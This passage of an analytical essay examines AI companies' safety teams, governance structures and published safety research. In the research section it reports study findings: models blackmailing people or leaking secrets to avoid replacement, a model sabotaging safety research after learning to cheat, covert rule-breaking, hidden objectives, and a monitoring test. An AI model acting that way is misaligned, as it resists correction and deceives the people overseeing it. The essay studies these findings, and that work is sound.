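Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, and less on theoretical ways to make later ones safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of shift towards work whose results managers can see. There was also a respectable case for the shift. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the argument that safety researchers might do better inside the main research group than in an isolated team, although he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

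The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* counted seven departures between November 2023 and May 2024 among staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By August, only about 16 of about 30 such staff remained, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Those who had left included John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over Leike's role in May.

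The figure of 30 came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher and critic of the company who had quit in April. It leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. He did not compare it with turnover among the rest of OpenAI's staff, so the count alone can't show that safety researchers were unusually likely to leave. Kokotajlo thought those who left were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. He also told Goldman that incentives helped explain the views of those who stayed. He said that what counts as reasonable inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives, so he was not surprised that AI companies conclude it would be good for humanity if they won the race.

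Until that May, former employees had a strong financial reason not to say such things. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, and Willison reproduces the main passage of her report. The agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise the company or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it after signing, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and The Decoder reported that he told Vox this meant giving up equity worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

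Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over employees' equity. Altman had signed them, according to Business Insider. He may not have read every clause, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban bound both sides, according to NBC Los Angeles.

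The agreements matter for judging predictions as well as for judging OpenAI. Anyone following the Superalignment team from outside between July 2023 and May 2024 heard very few complaints from people who had left, and could easily have taken this as a good sign. Some of the sources who later told Kahn about the chip shortage stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

### The teams that followed

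OpenAI had several other groups with related duties, including the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

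A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. It lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had gone to other teams and that Achiam had become the company's "chief futurist".

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving OpenAI as it put its safety and research teams under a single vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied this and said that the team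 still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The two sides may partly be disagreeing about whether a group whose members report to different managers counts as a team.

OpenAI continued to do safety work after losing the team. In the same week of August 2026, it said that new safety monitoring, introduced after a security incident involving its own models, was adding about 20 per cent to the computing power it needed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the figure from 2023 is a coincidence, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing. But OpenAI was now willing to keep using a lot of extra computing power for safety when the danger came from models it was already running, whereas the Superalignment team had worked on models that did not yet exist.

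In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in outsiders to help check its models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company to assess its safeguards and the alignment of its models. OpenAI can end the arrangement but can't reassign the assessors to a product team.

### Safety teams that grew

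Google DeepMind's safety team is older than Superalignment, and Leike worked on it before he joined OpenAI. In August 2024 its leaders, including Rohin Shah, reported that the part of the team working on AGI had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. It had therefore almost doubled while its counterpart at OpenAI lost nearly half its staff.

Anthropic's safety research grew too. Leike moved there in May 2024 to lead a team working on much the same problems he had worked on at OpenAI. Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research team, who resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to act on one's values. But the company has kept large groups working on alignment and on understanding how models work internally. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published what share of computing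 power its safety researchers get, so a comparison with OpenAI can cover only the size and survival of the teams.

A model in which companies care only about profit doesn't explain why three competitors treat similar teams so differently. Linch's suggestion, that a company's position matters more than its conduct, explains only a little more. It fits Google DeepMind, which can rely on Google's other revenue, but it doesn't explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both depend on selling AI.

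A more careful version of the incentive model holds that a safety team survives if it helps with products, recruitment or reputation. This fits Anthropic, which presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful company. But under this version, OpenAI's Superalignment team should have survived too. In the investigation that TheZvi quotes, Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool", and it also won OpenAI much praise. TheZvi suggests that Altman's early emphasis on AI risk may itself have followed his incentives, because OpenAI relied on employees who saw it as an especially noble place to work.

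The timing of the costs and benefits may explain the difference. OpenAI got most of the benefit when it announced the team, but would have had to pay for the chips every quarter. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave if Altman did not return, which showed its leaders that they could keep most employees without satisfying the safety researchers. So a better rule might be that a team survives if closing it would soon lose the company a launch, a sale or people it can't replace.

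This rule came after the events, so the Superalignment case can't count as evidence for it. The Preparedness team is a fairer test, because OpenAI's own framework requires tests for dangerous capabilities before a launch. If OpenAI did disband that team, the rule is wrong about which teams survive, but it could still be right that the work continues if other staff took over the tests. The term "reputation" needs care, because an analyst can say that almost any surviving team improves a company's image.

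### What people expected in July 2023

The responsible-developer model would have predicted that OpenAI would keep its promise. In Clymer's plan, one of the main things Magma does is prepare to use AI for safety research, and a developer worried about superintelligence would give this work more resources as its models improved. The prediction is wrong even after allowing for competition, because Magma still accepts safety work that slows it down by up to 5 per cent when it is in a hurry, which is more than OpenAI seems to have accepted for this team.

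An incentive analyst would have found this case harder to predict than it looks in hindsight. Customers wanted ChatGPT and chips were scarce, which suggested that the team would get less than the promised 20 per cent of computing power, potentially worth more than $1 billion. But breaking such a prominent promise risked driving away researchers whom OpenAI badly wanted to keep, and Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was a co-founder with a seat on the board. A sensible analyst would have predicted that the team would survive but get less computing power than most people expected. They would have been wrong about its survival, largely because nobody foresaw that Sutskever would help to dismiss Altman and lose his influence.

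It is hard to find anyone who wrote down even that much. Shapira criticised the project that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, but he gave advice rather than a prediction. People bet on the research on Manifold, a prediction market. One question, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, had a deadline of 2027, and another asked whether OpenAI would eventually admit that it had missed its four-year goal. Neither asked whether the team would still exist in a year or how much computing power it would get.

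The first of those missing questions would have been easy to settle, because the team's break-up became public within days. A bet on computing power would have been much harder to judge, because OpenAI had not defined the 20 per cent and the only figures came from people who spoke to journalists after the team broke up.

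## Nonprofit control of OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever lost his influence at OpenAI because he voted to dismiss Sam Altman and the dismissal failed. It should have worked under the company's rules, since the founders had put a nonprofit board in charge, with the power to overrule the chief executive and every investor. A developer that feared a catastrophe might well choose this arrangement, because directors with no money at stake find it easier to say no to executives and investors.

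### Who could overrule whom

As a nonprofit, OpenAI at first had donors but no owners. Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The directors chose their own successors, and no shareholder could vote them out. The main outside check on them was the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated. Those officials can go to court if a charity misuses its assets.

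In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. It included a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and was close to building AGI. OpenAI's leaders worried that a race in the last stage of development would leave too little time for safety. They would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI, so it could always find a reason to keep competing.

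Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

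In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from February 2023, Altman presented these rules as a safeguard against the company's own incentives. He cited the Charter's promise to assist rather than race, and the cap on returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to risk a catastrophe for unlimited profit. This is about as close as OpenAI came to an advance prediction from the responsible-developer model. The board tried to use its power in November 2023.

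### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The four also removed Greg Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that day. Three senior researchers resigned that night.

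On Saturday OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not because of malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices. Investors began to press for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman came back to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and the directors hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. That weekend they also asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic would consider a merger, and he declined. Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

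By Monday morning about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. They said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 had signed by the end of the day, including Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. The old board's members gave way without being legally overruled, because the company was about to lose almost all its employees and its main supplier of computing power was offering them new jobs.

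### Equity, loyalty and silence

The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign. An engineer with shares worth $2 million (an invented figure) might have expected to sell some of them within weeks. Without Altman the sale would probably collapse, and if most of her colleagues left, her shares might become almost worthless. Signing carried little financial risk, because Microsoft had also offered to match people's pay. Once several hundred others had signed, anyone who refused could expect to be left at a company with few employees. These incentives explain the speed of the revolt rather well.

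It doesn't explain why three researchers resigned on Friday. Nobody had yet offered them jobs at Microsoft, and they were giving up their part in the sale, so loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors is a better explanation. The signatures on Monday are much weaker evidence of loyalty. Business Insider later reported that many employees didn't want to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign.

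The directors also made their position much worse by not explaining themselves, even though they had more evidence than they shared. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. The public learned of it in 2025 from his testimony in Musk's lawsuit. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that she and other directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Staff heard none of this during the five days when it could have changed their minds. An employee who cared only about safety had no particular reason to side with the board, especially after a senior executive said that safety was not the issue.

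Nobody can say how many people signed for each reason, since most probably had several. Judging by the timing, I think equity made the revolt nearly unanimous, and the directors' silence left them without even a small faction of supporters.

According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories quoted this as proof that the board was unfit. The remark would be normal at Clymer's Magma, which may "self-destruct" by letting others overtake it. The directors were reasoning from the mission, but they needed the cooperation of people who also had jobs, friends and savings to think about. Many of them may also have sincerely believed that the world would be better off if OpenAI survived.

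The episode is weaker evidence about safety than its fame suggests. According to Stokel-Walker, outside reviewers later concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's models. Staff might behave differently if a board stopped a particular model and published the test results that had alarmed its members.

### The attempt to end nonprofit control

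In September 2024 news broke that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. That December the company confirmed the outline of the plan, under which the business would become a public benefit corporation with its own board, while the nonprofit would own shares and spend its money on charitable work. Investors were pushing hard for a change. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and an investment of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank in 2025 could shrink to $20 billion without a restructuring.

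Critics who based their predictions on the profit motive had forecast in 2024 that a company would keep an unusual legal structure only until it cost serious money. OpenAI's structure was now costing it serious money, so this was a fair test of their forecast.

Former employees and charities petitioned the two attorneys general to intervene. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, though the company still planned to abolish the cap on profits. SoftBank went on investing, which suggests that investors had wanted unlimited returns more than the right to choose directors.

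OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new corporation. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

An invented example shows what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose that everyone else's capped returns add up to $2 trillion.

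| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26 per cent, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Little or nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better than it would have under the profit cap if OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, but worse if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history. The founders designed the cap for the AGI case.

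The attorneys general attached conditions. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation could appoint and remove every director of the corporation. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that these protections were stronger than those in earlier proposals. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and she thought it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, which partly addresses her concern.

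OpenAI dropped some promises without any official objecting. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer included the promise to step aside for a safer project. By then, both safeguards that Altman had cited in February 2023 were gone.

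### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded into a business. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI rejected it, but the bid made it harder to argue that control of the company was worth very little. In March the judge in his lawsuit, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring but offered a quick trial.

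Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

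Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as support on the main question. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that, if the case had gone further, the court would have decided whether OpenAI's co-founders misused Musk's donations and broke their promises to him. The litigation pressured OpenAI and revealed documents, but the attorneys general did more to preserve the nonprofit's control.

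### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, and its founders created a different check on the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors. The number of directors they elect was to rise from one of five to two and then three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

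Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, argued in May 2024 that Anthropic's Trust might be powerless. The company had acknowledged that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It had not said how large a majority that would take or published the trust agreement.

That agreement was still private in October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) analyzed who controlled the company. By then the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, so its powers had grown roughly as promised. But one of its seats was vacant, which left it with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

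A trustee who might want an executive job later also has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that he had been a lenient trustee.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising about $81 billion in the main offering. Investors got very little control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held jointly by the company's seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that this vote elects three directors and the Trust elects the other four. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock,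 but their shares carry no general vote. Before the offering, preferred investors chose one director themselves.

The offering also introduced a check on the Trust. *Anthropic上市在即* (ifeng, 2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that one of the four directors the Trust appoints needs the approval of the board's nominating committee, which can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*). The Trust may therefore be able to choose only three of the seven directors freely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on one seat, rather than having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did to defeat their board.

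Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
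|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The directors themselves | The Foundation | The Trust (four) and the founders (three) |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |
| Who can enforce the public mission from outside | Attorneys general | Attorneys general, with written conditions | Mainly shareholders |

The last row shows Anthropic's weak point. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, but few are likely to sue if the neglect made the company more profitable.

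Anthropic also depends on its suppliers, as OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023. Zinner puts its long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner cautions that the rights in these contracts are not evidence that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

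### When legal control counted

The responsible-developer model failed badly in November 2023. Anyone who had read OpenAI's rules and expected the board to have final authority was wrong within five days. The incentive model did better because it directs attention to the people and computers a company cannot do without. But few of its users had expected employees to decide the outcome, and some had expected them to push the other way. Shlegeris counted valuable employees who might quit among those who could make a company more careful, but OpenAI's employees used the threat of quitting to defeat the directors.

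An account based only on profit did poorly in 2025. It correctly predicted the end of the profit cap, but not that the nonprofit would keep the right to choose the directors when investors had tens of billions of dollars depending on the restructuring. The outcome differed from 2023 because this time OpenAI needed two state officials not to object to the restructuring, which employees could not secure by signing a letter. In 2023 it had needed its staff to come to work, which no charter could compel.

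Hardly anyone foresaw that the charity's most persistent defender in court would be Musk, who owns a rival AI company. He had strong commercial reasons to slow OpenAI down, and they helped keep the question of nonprofit control before a judge for two years.

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has yet publicly blocked a profitable model that the chief executive wanted to release, which is the case its designers had in mind. The events of 2023 suggest that either body would need to publish its evidence on the first day, before employees chose sides.

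## Which safety research the companies chose to do

Outsiders rarely see how AI companies make decisions, but they can read the research the companies publish. In September 2024, Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic, considered what a company would gain from each, and predicted which topics would grow. Such forecasts, dated and explicitly based on incentives, are rare. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

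### The forecast

Delaney and colleagues collected technical papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper counted if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They found 80. (A coding error had left some papers out of their first version, and IAPS still gives the old total of 61 on its website.)

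The forecasters considered three incentives: reputation, regulation, and whether the research would make the company's products more useful. They left out the values of leaders and staff because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topic, and they thought that profit might matter more as the stakes rose. The forecast therefore relies purely on the incentive model more than most forecasts do.

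| Category | What researchers do | Papers | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, including of work that is hard to check | 31 | More helpful, less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | Attracts researchers; may help with laws on explaining decisions, or hasten them |
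| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Access to high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Satisfies regulators, with tests the company can shape |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts by AI to gain power | 3 | Might make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 | More reliable products |
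| Safety by design | Look for safer alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | Nothing soon |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | Build misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | Could cause alarm, regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety | Study harm from AI systems interacting | 0 | Little, since blame for such harm is unclear |
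| AI control | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Could let the company deploy models it doesn't trust |

The four largest categories contained 69 of the 80 papers, and Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for them to shrink. They expected modest growth in research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, but thought model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design might progress slowly without support from governments, charities or universities.

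The most distinctive argument was about model organisms. A company that builds a deceptive model and publishes the result gives regulators evidence for new rules. It also makes itself easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew how its product could be unsafe.

### Hits and misses

| Category | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, interpretability, robustness, evaluations | No large decline | Hit |
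| AI control | Some growth | Hit |
| Honest AI | Some growth | Hit |
| Power-seeking | Some growth, if models began to show it | Hit |
| Unlearning | Some growth | Unclear |
| Multi-agent safety | Slow | Mostly a hit |
| Safety by design | Slow | Hit |
| Model organisms | Slow, except perhaps at Anthropic | Miss |

The prediction soon failed. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which its researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged four teams to discover it, and three did. That November the company reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. Delaney and colleagues had recognized that Anthropic might continue this work against its incentives, because its researchers pioneered the approach. But they had not made the same allowance for OpenAI, which showed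 in June 2025 that training a model on wrong answers in one narrow subject could make it misbehave in many others, and looked inside the model for the cause.

The two models' predictions differed most clearly in this category. Karnofsky's Magma publishes evidence that its own models are misaligned, whereas the incentive analysis implied that a company would rather not have such evidence. The responsible-developer model was right. An incentive analyst can now reply that alarming results attract researchers and press coverage and don't seem to have driven away Anthropic's customers, but that is an explanation after the fact, not a prediction.

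The successful predictions of growth deserve less credit. A prediction that research will "somewhat increase" sets no minimum, so going from no papers to two counts as a success. The forecast for control also had little to do with incentives. Delaney and colleagues found almost no incentives for companies to study control, and predicted growth if outside researchers could show that the approach was promising. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 included monitoring and restricted access as a second line of defence in case training failed to align a model. Anthropic helped develop SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent pursues a secret harmful task while another model tries to catch it. The safety monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026 applies a related idea in everyday use.

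Research on honesty is a better success for the incentive model, because the predicted reason for doing it fits what followed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers argued that standard tests encourage guessing by giving no credit for admitting uncertainty. Customers want that problem solved, but so would a responsible developer, so the success doesn't favour the incentive model over the responsible-developer model.

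Research on power-seeking grew as models became capable of it. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and found that models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets, for example to avoid being replaced. In September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced one OpenAI model's covert rule-breaking from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent.

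The result for unlearning depends on whether filtering training data counts as unlearning. In August 2025 Anthropic described filtering information about dangerous weapons out of training data. This serves the same purpose as unlearning, but it prevents the model from learning the material instead of removing it afterward. Delaney and colleagues had expected filtering to work less well than unlearning.

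Google DeepMind researchers published proposals in 2025 for controlled markets in which AI agents could trade, but the other two companies showed much less interest in multi-agent safety. The work closest to safety by design was probably a Google system from the same year that stops instructions hidden in an email or web page from redirecting an AI agent. It puts strict limits around an ordinary model, so it does not replace today's training methods.

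Interpretability, one of the large categories of research, continued but changed direction. Anthropic traced some of the steps by which Claude reaches an answer. Google DeepMind's team put less effort into a popular technique for finding concepts inside models after getting disappointing results from it.

### Who controls the tests

Delaney and colleagues also thought companies might prefer to develop safety evaluations themselves, because they could then shape the tests to suit their own work or make them easy to pass. Hiring outsiders would only partly solve this, since a company could favour evaluators with easier tests. Evaluations also suit a company that rewards measurable work, as the multitask theory predicts.

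Regulation has since strengthened the incentive to test. METR's December 2025 review of safety frameworks covers guidance from the European Union's code of practice as well as California's law. Outside testing has also grown, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* (2026) that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take trade secrets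 to another. A third person told Reuters that outsiders may need information a company considers secret to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). With new firms, Anthropic said it keeps a right to review and approve reports while the firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

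A responsible developer would also protect its secrets, especially any that would help a careless rival, but it would have less reason to choose its own evaluator. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined that September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, a firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. This fits the 2024 prediction fairly well.

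### Before and after deployment

Delaney and colleagues excluded research on systems already in use, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) focused on it in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies (the three in Delaney's study plus Meta and Microsoft). They used a keyword search and then a check with an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. To avoid double counting, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

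On that measure, about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities' were about safety. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before deployment. Only about 4 per cent of all company papers and 6 per cent of all university papers mentioned high-risk uses or problems of deployed AI, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

The topics differ more than the totals. The rates below follow from the adjusted counts that Strauss and colleagues give.

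| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did, but about misinformation at only a third of the universities' rate. Askell and colleagues' argument implied this pattern, because wrong answers annoy paying customers while misinformation mostly harms outsiders. This is a modest success for the incentive model, but the numbers are small, with 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation. The search also counted papers that had nothing to do with safety; only about a quarter of the medical papers were related to it.

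Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about existential risk, who tend to see the model itself as the source of danger. They argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm from their own products, and that outsiders lack the usage records they would need to study it. The lack of records helps to explain why universities, which have no such products to sell, neglected the same subjects.

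The gap has narrowed on some topics. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but in March 2025, the last month of their sample, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research on emotional dependence on ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with almost 1,000 people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a study that examined about 1.5 million conversations for signs of Claude distorting users' beliefs or decisions.

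### Interests, progress and secrecy

Incentives can't easily explain why companies in similar positions choose different topics. Anthropic wrote well over half of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' 2024 study (12 of either 17 or 19, since the study gives both totals). Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's focus on interpretability might reflect its values and history. The interests of particular researchers are probably a better explanation, because Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had already worked on interpretability at Google and OpenAI.

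When several companies take up a topic at once, scientific progress is more likely to be the reason. Nobody could learn much about scheming from models too weak to plan, and all three companies studied it once their models improved. Companies may also copy one another.

Staff interests can change as people leave. Fortune (2026) reported low morale and a series of departures at Google DeepMind, and said that some researchers there think work on Gemini is displacing open-ended science. The researchers who stay may be happier to work on products than those who left.

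Secrecy makes all these explanations harder to test. Delaney and colleagues warned that companies might withhold work on robustness because it would help attackers, and work on honesty because it would help competitors. A topic can therefore look neglected because companies have withheld valuable results. The share of a company's papers that cover safety also doesn't measure how much of its effort goes into safety, because companies publish little of their research on making leading models more capable.

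Several accounts describe companies restricting publication:

- Miles Brundage, the former head of AGI Readiness, gave publication limits as one reason for leaving OpenAI. Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, accepted that some limits were reasonable and said he had helped to write the company's policies, but "the constraints have become too much".
- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its competitive position. The report, relayed in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), cited seven current and former scientists.
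- Four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

Brundage's account is first-hand, and the other two rely largely on unnamed sources. None identifies a suppressed paper about misaligned AI. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. This fits the Financial Times report, but output also fell at several universities, so secrecy can't explain the whole decline.

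### What a responsible developer would have studied

Karnofsky's and Clymer's plans imply that Magma would learn to reward AI accurately for work that people struggle to check, search hard for hidden misbehaviour, and prepare to use AI for safety research. Redwood Research's work adds control to this list. By the end of 2025 the three companies had published something on every item, including tests that resemble Karnofsky's idea of giving an AI a chance to seize power and watching what it does. Their research matched the list much less closely in July 2024, before most of the work on control and model organisms.

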